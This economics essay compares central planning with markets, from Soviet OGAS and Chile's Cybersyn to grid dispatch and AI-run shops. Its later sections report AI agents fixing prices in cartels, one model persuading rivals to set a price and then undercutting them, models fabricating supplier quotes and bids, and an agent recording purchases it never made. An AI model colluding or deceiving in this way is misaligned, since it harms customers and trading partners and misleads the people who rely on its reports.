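False reports are one reason economists still disagree about how fast the Soviet economy grew. According to official statistics, national income rose 90-fold between 1928 and 1985, or about 8 per cent a year. In 1987 the economist Grigorii Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin published an estimate of six- to sevenfold, a little over 3 per cent a year. Western estimates, which the economist Gur Ofer surveyed in the same year, fall between the two. They put growth at nearly 6 per cent a year in the 1950s and about 2 per cent in the early 1980s. Productivity, measured as output per unit of labour and capital combined, rose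 by roughly 1.5 per cent a year in the 1960s and stopped rising in the 1970s.

Planners had evidently been good at moving people from farms to factories and at forcing up investment. They were much worse at getting more from each worker and machine, and by the 1970s few people were left to move. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, in *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world once they allowed for the country's investment in equipment and education.

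Robert Allen defends the earlier decades in *Farm to Factory* (2003). He argues that the Soviet Union of 1928 resembled the poor countries of Asia and Latin America more than it did Western Europe, and that its economy grew faster than nearly all of theirs until 1970. He blames the later slowdown largely on bad investment decisions, such as rebuilding obsolete plants and developing Siberia at enormous cost. The two accounts are compatible, since they mostly cover different periods and compare the Soviet Union with different rivals. But when one authority makes all the large investment decisions, its mistakes are large, so central planning may still be partly to blame even if Allen is right.

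Germany is a closer comparison because both halves had belonged to one economy until 1945. By most estimates, an East German worker produced between a third and a half as much as a West German at unification in 1990. However, the Soviet Union had taken factories and railway track from East Germany as reparations, and about 3 million people left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Planning and dictatorship were both reasons they left, and no statistical method can separate the two.

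### OGAS, the network that nobody built

*How Not to Network a Nation* (Peters, 2016) traces failed Soviet attempts to link the country's computers between 1959 and 1989. In the first, Anatoly Kitov, a military computer specialist, proposed that civilian planners use the army's machines. He fell from favour after going over his superiors' heads, according to Yee's (2017) review of the book.

In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, proposed a much larger civilian network, the All-State Automated System, known by its Russian initials as OGAS. P2P Foundation's *OGAS* describes a design with one computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 in other cities and up to 20,000 in factories and offices, exchanging data over telephone lines. Glushkov expected the network to take 30 years to become fully operational. He also wanted it to handle electronic payments and eventually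 make money unnecessary, but officials cut that part from the first draft and ordered the working papers destroyed.

CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* explains that the state would still have decided by plan, using computer models to predict where supply and demand would balance. Glushkov thought there was no alternative to computers. He estimated in the mid-1970s that managing the Soviet economy took about 10¹⁶ arithmetical operations a year. A person without a machine could do perhaps a million a year, so the job would have needed 10 billion people. One AI chip can now do 10¹⁶ operations in under a minute.

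On 1 October 1970 Glushkov asked the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, for the full system. He estimated that it would cost at least 100 billion roubles and save five times as much over fifteen years. New East Digital Archive reports that Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the premier, had promised their backing, but neither attended the meeting. Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, opposed OGAS because he saw it as a threat to his ministry. The project emerged "neither fully rejected nor approved", in a phrase that Yee quotes, and never received the money.

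The industrial ministries, Gosplan and the Central Statistical Administration also feared losing influence, according to TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*. A ministry that revealed its factories' true capacity could expect higher targets, and whichever agency ran the network would see everyone else's figures. Some liberal economists disliked OGAS because they wanted factories to have more freedom and thought the network would give Moscow more control.

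The party congress of 1971 approved the OGAS concept, according to the CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), which an outside contractor wrote, but P2P Foundation says the congress endorsed only local systems. Ministries and factories got computers, but nobody built the network. The CIA report puts expected spending on computing from 1966 to 1985 at 24.5 billion roubles, about a quarter of what Glushkov had requested. By the end of 1985 there were 3,672 computerised management systems for about 44,000 industrial enterprises, and most of them handled only accounting.

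A factory manager had little reason to want a computer. The machines were slow and unreliable, and installing them disrupted production and put his bonus at risk. A working system would have been even worse for him, because his superiors could then have seen what he had in stock.

Each ministry also built a system that was incompatible with the others, as the historian Slava Gerovitch describes in Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015). He reports that the number of documents in circulation rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every citizen. Such a fast 200-fold rise is hard to believe unless the later figure included things that the earlier one left out. He also reports that a manager who wanted to make an ordinary flat iron needed more than 60 signatures.

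In the early 1970s, Gosplan was testing a separate system for calculating plans. It divided the economy into one main problem for Gosplan and smaller ones for the ministries, which exchanged numbers with Gosplan. Andreff reports that 42 ministries and industrial departments had joined by 1972. The system worked well when Gosplan asked them for invented figures, but when it asked for real figures to prepare the plan for 1976 to 1990, the ministries and enterprises refused. The computers were the same in both cases, so weak computers cannot explain the refusal.

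Computers were still scarce. Gerovitch writes in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) that the Moscow institute responsible for designing a national system got its first computer in 1967. The institute had no building of its own, so it installed the machine in a local high school. When its economists asked the Defence Ministry to share its network, the ministry replied, "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money."

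American officials had expected far more. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that self-teaching computers might be running whole Soviet industries by 1970. When Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, visited the Soviet Union in 1964, the only modern automated plant he could find bottled champagne. In 2023, long after the Soviet collapse, Russian academics proposed a "digital Gosplan" on Glushkov's model, which would combine existing tax, customs and treasury databases, according to www1.ru's *Russia to create a "Digital Gosplan"* (2023).

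### Explanations of the Soviet failure

Peters blames the Soviet Union's failure to build a national computer network on unregulated competition among self-interested institutions. ARPANET, the American network that grew into the internet, went online in 1969 with government money and a collaborative group of researchers. According to the book's summary, each side behaved the way the other's economic system would suggest.

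In *The Uneasy History of the Soviet Internet*, Graham doubts that the Soviet Union could have avoided the problem. He argues that people who cannot compete for money compete for prestige and influence, and that a planned economy depends more heavily on its institutions cooperating. Yee's simpler explanation is that OGAS required rebuilding the entire economy, whereas ARPANET's early users were graduate students with no particular goal.

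The two networks also had different purposes, which supports Graham. Like the Soviet ministries, the American research groups had incompatible systems at first, but they stood to gain from using one another's computers and lost nothing by connecting. OGAS, by contrast, would have connected factories to the people who set their targets.

Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, asks why the Soviet Union failed to benefit from computing despite having plenty of good scientists. Engineers in Silicon Valley moved between start-ups that were trying many ideas at once, while officials in Moscow directed everything in Zelenograd, the nearby Soviet counterpart. Frey argues that central bureaucracies are good at copying existing technology because the goal is clear and they can compare a factory's results with known standards. When nobody knows what the technology should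 look like, in his view, officials cannot tell whether a team with poor results was unlucky or lazy.

This would explain why the Soviet economy grew quickly and then stagnated, which missing property rights alone cannot explain. It accounts less well for Soviet achievements at the technological frontier, such as the first satellite. In computing, the Soviet government got good results when it let teams compete. Gerovitch writes in Nautilus that it assigned two teams to build large military computers in 1950. One team's machine won in 1954 and went into service, and an improved version of the losing machine became the fastest computer in Europe. A planner can therefore support competing experiments, at least when a powerful customer such as the army wants the result badly enough to pay for both.

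Cottrell and Cockshott argue that the Soviet collapse does not settle whether planning can work. They compare those who think it does to someone who concluded from the *Hindenburg* airship disaster that no aircraft could ever safely carry large numbers of people. Soviet planners started with tonnes of steel and coal, when they should have worked backwards from what people needed. Marxist orthodoxy kept Leontief's tables and Kantorovich's methods out of favour until about 1959, and both stayed marginal in practice. Even in 1985, only 23 per cent of urban families had a telephone.

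They propose paying people in tokens for hours worked and comparing each product's price with the labour it took to make. If a coat contains 10 hours of labour and sells for 12 hours' worth of tokens, coat factories get more workers and materials the next year. If it sells for 8, they get fewer. This would be better than rewarding factories for tonnage. But factories would still have to report how much labour they needed, and a manager who wanted an easy year could report 12 hours for the coat.

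Cottrell and Cockshott are right that one failed design does not rule out all others, especially since no planned economy had modern AI. AI would remove the shortage of computing power, but it would not give a ministry a reason to connect sensors that could expose its hidden stockpiles. For most of its existence, the Soviet government had the legal power to demand true figures, but it rarely got them.

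### Chile's Cybersyn

Chile's government tried a much smaller system, called Cybersyn. Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president in November 1970 and began nationalising industry. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, an official at the state development agency, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, asking for help running the new state firms. Eden Medina's history *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) describes the system they built.

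Factories sent figures on output, raw materials and absent workers to Santiago by telex, a network of linked teleprinters. Software on a mainframe compared the figures with a forecast and flagged unusual changes. The warning went first to the factory's manager, and to a higher level only if the problem persisted beyond an agreed time. Beer wanted this rule to protect the factories' independence. The team also worked on a computer model of the Chilean economy and built an operations room, where officials would sit in seven swivel chairs surrounded by screens.

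The telex network proved useful in October 1972, when about 40,000 lorry owners and drivers went on strike against the government and blocked the roads into Santiago. Officials used it to find out which roads were open and where supplies were running out. One of them later said that the network had helped bring supplies into the city with only about 200 lorries. It is hard to tell how much difference the network made, because the estimate comes from someone involved and the strike ended only after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet.

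The strike also tested very little of Cybersyn. Officials sent each other messages and made the decisions themselves, without the forecasting software or the economic model. The software ran on data from some factories, but often too slowly. Medina tells of a cement factory director who saw that coal was running short and travelled to the mine to deal with the shortage. Cybersyn's warning about the coal arrived several days later.

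By May 1973 about a quarter of the nationalised firms had joined Cybersyn to some degree. The operations room existed only as a prototype, and nobody used it to run the economy before the military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project. Cottrell and Cockshott cite Chile as proof of what a government can do with modest resources and clear aims. This is fair with regard to communications, but Cybersyn never allocated resources between industries, so it did not test whether a computer could replace prices.

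### Planning, slumps and monopoly in market economies

Market economies have also relied on planning, most of all in wartime. When the United States began rearming, officials gave each military order a priority rating, but they rated so many orders as urgent that the ratings became much less useful. From 1943 the War Production Board mainly used metal quotas instead. The armed services and other agencies reported how much steel, copper and aluminium they needed, the board cut their requests to fit the supply, and each contractor passed on part of its share to its suppliers. By controlling three materials, the board could influence thousands of products without planning each one.

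American factories made about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944. But in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), the economic historian Alexander Field finds that manufacturing productivity fell during the war, partly because firms were making unfamiliar products and partly because of shortages and hoarding. Private American firms therefore picked up some of the habits of Soviet managers as soon as they received materials by quota.

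France planned in peacetime without giving orders to private firms. Its planning agency brought together officials, state companies and industry representatives to agree on forecasts and investment priorities. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud, quoted by Andreff, thought that no serious businessman believed markets supplied all the information needed for long-term decisions. A steelmaker deciding whether to build a mill cannot look up the price of steel in ten years, but it can invest more confidently if carmakers and railways have discussed how much they expect to buy.

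French output grew by about 5 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973, although West Germany grew slightly faster without such a plan. From 1971 the planners stopped trying to cover the whole economy and used a model to compare a few broad policies. The last plan ended in 1992. Frey argues that the system worked while France was adopting known technology and failed once computing made the future harder to forecast. Andreff puts more weight on global trade, which left national planners with less to control.

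Markets have failed on a large scale too. Between 1929 and 1933 American output fell by more than a quarter and unemployment reached about 25 per cent, although the mines, mills and workers were still there. No single firm could fix this by hiring, because its new workers would have spent most of their wages on other firms' products. Soviet industry grew rapidly in the same years, while millions of people in the countryside starved. The industrial growth made planning attractive to many Western economists.

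Private monopoly also has a mixed record. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, had enough money and security to fund Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented in 1947. A 1956 settlement with the government forced AT&T to license its existing patents free of charge. Martin Watzinger and colleagues, in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), found that this led to a lasting rise in innovation outside telecommunications, but no measurable rise within the industry, where AT&T could still keep competitors out. The result suggests that sharing a dominant firm's technology may not increase innovation in its industry if the firm still controls access to customers.

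Frey credits later American cases with opening the way for software and internet companies. Antitrust pressure led IBM to sell software separately from its machines, and the government broke up AT&T in 1984. Japanese conglomerates faced looser rules and could own parts of their suppliers, which helped them coordinate. By 1980 their car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones, but in software the same close ties shut out new firms.

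Besides policing competition, the American state funded and bought new technology. Its military and space programmes bought nearly all the country's early integrated circuits, before they were cheap enough for ordinary customers. The defence research agency that paid for ARPANET also funded artificial intelligence at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Marvin Minsky recalled having so much money that he never had to choose between projects. Both state and market played a part in these cases. The state provided much of the money and the first customers, while many separate teams and companies decided what to try.

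### China's two prices for one product

Chinese leaders began loosening the planned economy in 1978 but kept the plan. Under the dual-track system, which covered most of heavy industry by 1985, a state factory still had to deliver its quota at the plan price, but it could sell any extra output at whatever price buyers would pay.

Suppose a mill must deliver 100 tonnes of steel to a railway at a plan price of $300 a tonne. It could make another 20 tonnes at a cost of $500 a tonne, but it has no reason to do so at the plan price, even though a carmaker would pay $600 a tonne.

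| Arrangement | Steel made (tonnes) | Railway pays | Carmaker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 100 | $30,000 | – |
| Quota plus market sales | 120 | $30,000 | $12,000 |
| Market price for everything | 120 | $60,000 | $12,000 |

With two tracks, the mill makes the extra 20 tonnes and earns a $2,000 profit on them, while the railway pays the same as before. If the government freed all prices at once, the country would have the same amount of steel, but the railway's bill would double and it might have to lay off workers.

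The railway also has a new reason to economise. If it can manage with 90 tonnes and the rules allow it to resell the rest, it can sell the carmaker 10 tonnes for $6,000 that it bought for $3,000. Each extra tonne is therefore worth $600 to everyone, whatever the plan price. Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland showed in *Reform without Losers* (2000) that the system can make some people better off and nobody worse off, provided the government enforces the old quotas and does not raise them.

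The market track grew much faster than the plan. By the early 1990s it covered most industrial goods, and the government could abolish most of the remaining plan prices with little disruption. The economy grew by more than 9 per cent a year on average over the 1980s. Part of that growth came from other changes, including the return of farming to households, the rise of small rural factories and foreign investment.

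The problems came from the gap between the two prices. Anyone who could get 10 tonnes of steel at the plan price could resell it for a profit of $3,000, so officials and their relatives could profit by selling access to it. Consumer prices rose by more than 18 per cent in 1988, and anger over inflation and official profiteering helped bring protesters into the streets in 1989.

The Chinese case also weakens Mises's claim that real prices for capital goods need private owners. The state owned most of the steel mills, yet their sales above quota produced prices that buyers and sellers used in their decisions. His followers can reply that managers could keep part of the profit, which gave them some of an owner's motives, and that China could consult world prices. Even so, China did not have to choose between a complete plan and full private ownership. A government could also use the system to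 increase planning, by adding a quota to a private industry and leaving the rest of its output to the market.

The Soviet Union tried a partial reform of its own from 1987, with much worse results. *The Transition to a Market Economy* (1992), by Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, attributes this to weak enforcement. China made its factories deliver their quotas before they sold anything elsewhere, while Soviet suppliers could increasingly ignore theirs. In the steel example, the mill would sell the railway's steel to the carmaker for $600 a tonne, even if the railway needed it more, because the rules would stop the railway from offering more than $300.

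## Tests of computed allocation in power grids, simulations and AI-run markets

The operators of American power grids draw up a new plan every few minutes from prices that plant owners have offered, whereas Gosplan drew up its annual balances from reports that managers had good reason to falsify. One body has to plan for the whole grid because supply must match demand at every moment, which leaves no time for negotiation.

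The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's guide *Energy Markets* describes two linked markets that a non-profit operator runs in many regions. In the first, held a day ahead, plant owners offer to produce power in each hour at a stated price, and the operator chooses the cheapest set of offers that will meet forecast demand. In the second, held on the day, the operator revises the plan every few minutes as demand shifts, the wind drops or equipment fails.

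### One dispatch of a power grid

Suppose a city needs 600 megawatts (MW) and three plants have made offers, priced per megawatt-hour (MWh):

| Plant | Capacity (MW) | Offer per MWh | Output with no line limit (MW) | Output if the line carries 500 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydro, in the mountains | 400 | $20 | 400 | 400 |
| Gas, in the mountains | 300 | $35 | 200 | 100 |
| Oil, in the city | 300 | $80 | 0 | 100 |

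The operator takes the cheapest power first, so hydro supplies 400 MW and gas supplies the other 200 MW. The price is $35 per megawatt-hour because the gas plant would supply the next megawatt. Both plants receive that price, so the hydro plant gets $15 per megawatt-hour more than its offer.

If the line from the mountains can carry only 500 MW, the oil plant must supply the rest. Another megawatt would still cost $35 in the mountains but $80 in the city, so the two places have different prices. Real prices also include the energy lost along the line. One more megawatt of line capacity would save the $45 difference each hour, so investors can see where a new line or plant would be worth most. The operator's calculation produces these prices as shadow prices, without any bargaining.

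ERCOT's *Real Time Market Operations* (2025) shows how the main Texas grid operator sets output, reserves and prices together every five minutes, subject to many limits. For example, a plant that can produce 300 MW and has sold 50 MW as reserve can run at no more than 250 MW. A battery that promises 100 MW of the slowest kind of reserve must hold enough charge to deliver it for four hours.

Some power plants must run at a fixed output or not at all. As with the indivisible cement plant, there may then be no price at which every plant would choose the output that the cheapest plan assigns it. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 mostly eastern states, calculates output first and then sets prices in a separate step, according to the copy of its manual in ps-wiki's *Energy Market*. Operators also pay extra to plants that would otherwise lose money by following orders.

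The software cannot make power plants offer electricity at their true cost. With no line limit, the gas plant could ask for $79 and still sell 200 MW, because the only alternative is oil at $80. The price would more than double without any change in the plan. If fifty gas plants were competing, a rival asking $36 would take the sale. Where competition is too weak, operators can replace a suspicious offer with an estimate of the plant's costs. This does not stop every trick. During California's power crisis of 2000 and 2001, Enron traders collected payments for relieving congestion that existed only in the schedules they had submitted.

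Dispatch works because meters can measure electricity, engineers know the limits of the plants and lines, and a plant owner who offers power at too low a price loses money. It shows that a computer can set good prices for one product inside a market economy. It does not test Mises's claim about an economy in which nobody trades things like fuel and turbines, because plant owners buy both in ordinary markets.

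The dispatch software also leaves most long-term decisions, including what to build, to others, although FERC (2020) lists efficient investment among the goals of its price rules. The software could not have invented the grid battery. Sony first sold lithium-ion batteries in 1991, for camcorders, and power companies bought them in large numbers only much later, after demand from phones and electric cars had made them cheap.

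People also have to decide what the calculation should aim for. In February 2021 a winter storm froze power plants and gas wells in Texas, and the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut off millions of customers. Its software treated the blackouts as a fall in demand, so prices dropped well below the legal limit of $9,000 per MWh despite the extreme shortage. State regulators ordered ERCOT to charge the full $9,000, and later lowered the limit to $5,000. Which figure was right depends on how much heating a home is worth and who should pay for it, and better software would not have settled those questions.

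### A planner and a market in the same simulated economy

Simulations can test a planner and a market under the same conditions, which is impossible in a real country. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) compares the two in simulated economies of 150 industries. The planner sees demand with an error of about 3 per cent, uses an input-output table to calculate the output needed, and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, 140 firms change their output and prices over ten rounds. An enhanced market has steadier prices and an emergency supply equal to 22 per cent of demand, compared with 10 per cent in the basic market.

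A score called the loss combines eleven kinds of harm, including shortages, inequality, corruption and pollution. Lower is better:

| System | Mean loss, ten training worlds | Mean loss, five further worlds | Share of essential demand unmet in a fuel crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Market | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Enhanced market | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

The planner beat the enhanced market in all 15 worlds under each of 25 ways of weighting the harms. An automated search found no conditions under which the planner lost, but the search ran for only 18 steps in each type of world.

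Fernández Salguero then audited the program and concluded that it does not show planning is better. The planner uses a table showing which industries supply which others, while the firms neither use it nor buy inputs from one another. The program also assigns 140 firms to 150 industries at random, which leaves an average of about 59 industries without a firm. In a representative world, 61 industries, or 41 per cent, had none. Firms cannot move into an empty industry, however high the price rises, whereas the planner can produce in all of them without set-up costs.

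The empty industries cannot explain the whole gap. Even if they supplied nothing and were as common among essential goods as among other goods, they would account for only 0.41 of the market's 0.78 shortfall in the fuel crisis. Firms in the other industries must also have produced far too little, as expected when they cannot invest in new capacity.

The scoring also favours the planner. The program sets the planner's rights violations to zero and has it supply at least 94 per cent of essential demand where capacity allows, which is close to what the score rewards. A market with strategic reserves and emergency rationing might do just as well, so the fuel crisis mainly tests whether a rule for essential goods helps.

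In a separate test, users exaggerate their needs by 15 to 140 per cent, and lying nearly always leaves them worse off. But the simulated auditor already has a good estimate of each user's true needs, and nobody can bribe or mislead it. Gosplan had no such estimate, and its informants lied at every level. The simulation's list of products is also fixed, so neither the planner nor the firms can invent new ones. The planner therefore passed an easier test than a real planner would face.

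### Taxes and shared funds designed by AI

An AI planner could also set the rules of an economy and let people decide how to respond. In 2020 Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce, an American software company, tried this with the AI Economist. Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money, while an AI planner set the tax rate for each income bracket. The workers and the planner both learned by trial and error. The planner's goal was to maximise productivity multiplied by equality, and its taxes scored 16 per cent higher on that measure than a standard tax formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez.

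The workers found ways around the taxes, such as alternating years of high and low income. When the researchers tried an AI tax schedule on human players, it did about as well as Saez's formula on the same measure. An economy with an output of 100 and an equality score of 0.5 gets 50 points on this measure, as does one with an output of 62.5 and an equality score of 0.8. Choosing this measure therefore means accepting that the second economy's greater equality is worth the loss of more than a third of output.

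A 2025 successor, the *LLM Economist* by Seth Karten and colleagues, replaced the simple workers with up to 100 language models simulating people with backgrounds drawn from American census data. Another language model set the taxes and again achieved higher total welfare than Saez's formula. The simulated workers are more varied, but their responses to a tax are weaker evidence than those of real workers.

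DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used human players from the start. In an experiment that Raphael Koster and colleagues published in 2022, four people each received some coins and chose how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided it among them. Suppose one player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while three players have 2 coins each and put in everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, which different rules would divide as follows:

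| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The researchers trained an AI system to find a rule that people would vote for. Its rule was closest to the last one, but it gave almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. The rule won a majority of votes against each of the usual alternatives. A majority is an imperfect test of fairness here, because three poorer players can always outvote one richer player.

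In 2025 Koster and colleagues reported on a harder game, in which the shared fund could run out. An AI system decided how much to give each player, and the players decided how much to return. The system learned to give more when the fund was large and to give less, for a time, to players who kept too much. Total gains were larger and more equally shared than under the other rules. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that worked similarly and that players could understand, and the players preferred it.

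In all these studies, researchers with no stake in the outcome chose the goal, and the players could not change it. A government could train the same tools to maximise its own support, or let only some people vote, and none of the experiments tested what would prevent this.

### Shops run by AI

A planner also needs someone to carry out its decisions, and tests of AI managers have had mixed results. In *Project Vend*, a version of Anthropic's Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes for less than they cost.

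The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used newer models and expanded to New York and London. The AI shopkeeper could now see what it had paid for each item, and it was instructed to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, after which discounts fell by about 80 per cent. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite the chief executive.

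Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses. When an employee proposed fixing the price of onions for delivery in January, neither agent noticed that a 1958 American law bans such contracts, and another employee had to point it out. A ministry that used copies of one model to check each other's work would have the same problem on a larger scale.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, head of Anthropic's project partner Andon Labs, thought humans could hardly run the vending machine better. Andon Labs also had AI agents running a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden. The agents hired human staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs. But when Fortune journalists sent an Andon agent dozens of simultaneous requests for supplies ahead of a conference, it lost track of orders,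 recorded purchases it had not made, and then bought everything the night before the event. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's terms, the agent was a headquarters with more information than it could process.

The Swedish café shows that an AI manager can lack simple local facts. In an account by Andon Labs that Willison (2026) quotes, the agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. It then suggested using a high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The missing facts were not tacit knowledge, since anyone could have written down that there was no stove. In September 2026, a headline reproduced in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described the San Francisco shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

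Results in simulation have improved much more steadily. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending business for a simulated year, dealing with late deliveries and dishonest suppliers. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average in February 2026, according to Futurism, and Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182 in July, according to TechFeed. The simulation has no broken ovens or bored customers, which may be why its agents look more capable than those running real shops.

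### Agents that bargain with one another

If AI agents did most buying and selling, markets could handle far more detail than people have time for. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would like to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. One employee received a snowboard identical to his own, because his agent had correctly inferred his taste but had no information that he already had one.

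Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had Claude Opus 4.5 and others had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

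People with the weaker model hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is perfectly fair, against 4.05 for people with the stronger model. Of the 28 people who used both models, in different versions of the trial, 11 preferred the weaker one's results. The trial was small and conducted among colleagues, but it bears on the hope that competition will keep AI suppliers in check, because a hospital that cannot tell that its agent bargains badly has no reason to switch to another.

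In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a larger market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants and builders and negotiated with the businesses' agents. The best models came close to the best possible outcome, but only when the search system worked ideally. Results got much worse as the number of options grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product. Prices in such a market would reflect how quickly sellers answer more than what buyers want.

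### Agents that fix prices

Competition between AI agents also fails if they collude. In July 2026 Andon Labs put three models in charge of rival vending machines at one location. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. According to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) summarises, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose customers want 300 bottles a day. If the three machines share the sales at $2.15, each earns $65. By charging one cent less, Sol could sell all 300 and earn $192. The others would respond the next day, so whether cheating pays depends on how much an agent cares about later rounds. If an undercut agreement ends in a price war with no profits, n equal sellers will keep to it only when

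δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

where δ is the value today of a dollar earned in the next round. Three sellers need a δ of at least two thirds, and ten sellers need 0.9. Software that changes its prices every minute has only a minute to wait for the next round, so its δ is close to 1 and even many sellers could sustain a high price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments use identical agents in very simple markets. In the formula, a single impatient seller is enough to break the agreement, unless the others give it a larger share.

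Agents can keep prices high without discussing an agreement. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that two simple learning programs, with no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate, learned to keep prices well above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other punished it with a price war, and then both gradually raised prices again. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that such programs were impractical because they took so long to train and competitors might exploit them.

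Language models need no such training. In the first experiments of this kind, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that GPT-4 agents quickly settled on high prices, and that small changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices were. Agents can also divide a market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms with a memory of past rounds came to specialise in different products, again without communicating. The paper tries to prevent such division with public rules and penalties for the agents, extending AI-era policy design from taxes to competition.

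Newer models have not reliably behaved better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model formed fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and showed no deception or power-seeking, but earned lower profits. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the next model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation. It also invented a cheaper competing quote to get a better price from a supplier, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while reaching the record balance in the vending simulation.

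These results weaken the case for AI managers under central planning too. An AI manager told to meet a target at a steel mill might lie to the planning board as readily as Fable 5 lied to its supplier, even though it would have no wish for an easier life. Nobody has tested a planner that depends on reports from thousands of such agents, some of which might collude.

The best evidence from a real market concerns much simpler software. German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms widely in about 2017, and Stephanie Assad and colleagues later studied the effect on profit margins. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. Where there were two or three competitors, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software, which suggests that the algorithms had weakened competition and not just cut costs. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index would not show this, because the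 stations' shares of sales need not change when they stop undercutting each other.

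## How concentrated the AI industry is

The AI agents that ran shops and negotiated over bicycles used models from a handful of companies. Those companies rent most of their chips from a few cloud providers, and one manufacturer in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Models, cloud computing and chip manufacturing are separate markets, so one firm could come to control one of them while the other two stayed competitive.

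### Training costs and running costs

A leading AI model costs billions of dollars to develop and comparatively little to run for one more customer. If F is a firm's yearly spending on training and research, c is the cost of serving one customer for a year, and q is the number of customers, then

average cost = F/q + c

Suppose developing a model costs $4 billion, serving each customer costs $600, and there are 5 million customers. If one firm serves them all, the average cost per customer is $800 + $600 = $1,400. If two firms each develop a model and take half the customers, the average rises to $1,600 + $600 = $2,200, and the total cost rises from $7 billion to $11 billion. Economists call such a market a natural monopoly, because one firm can supply it more cheaply than two.

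Anthropic's figures for 2025 are similar. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, against revenue of $4.5 billion. After paying to run the models, Anthropic had $1.8 billion left towards the $4.1 billion for training and research. At the same margin, it would have needed sales of about $10 billion to cover all its compute.

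If the two firms in the example sold identical models and kept undercutting each other, the price would fall towards $600 and neither would recover its $4 billion. One would have to leave the market, or they would have to make their models different enough that some customers preferred one and some the other.

A growing market should make room for more firms if the fixed cost, F, stays the same. With F at $4 billion and 50 million customers, the average cost is $680 for one firm and $760 for two, a difference of only 12 per cent. But the economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that when firms can win customers by spending more on quality, a larger market may lead to higher spending instead of more firms. In AI, the cost of training a leading model has risen about 2.4-fold a year, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

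In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra also describe economies of scope. The same model can draft contracts and write software, so its developer can spread the cost of training across both markets. Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition at the time but thought these economies could concentrate the industry later.

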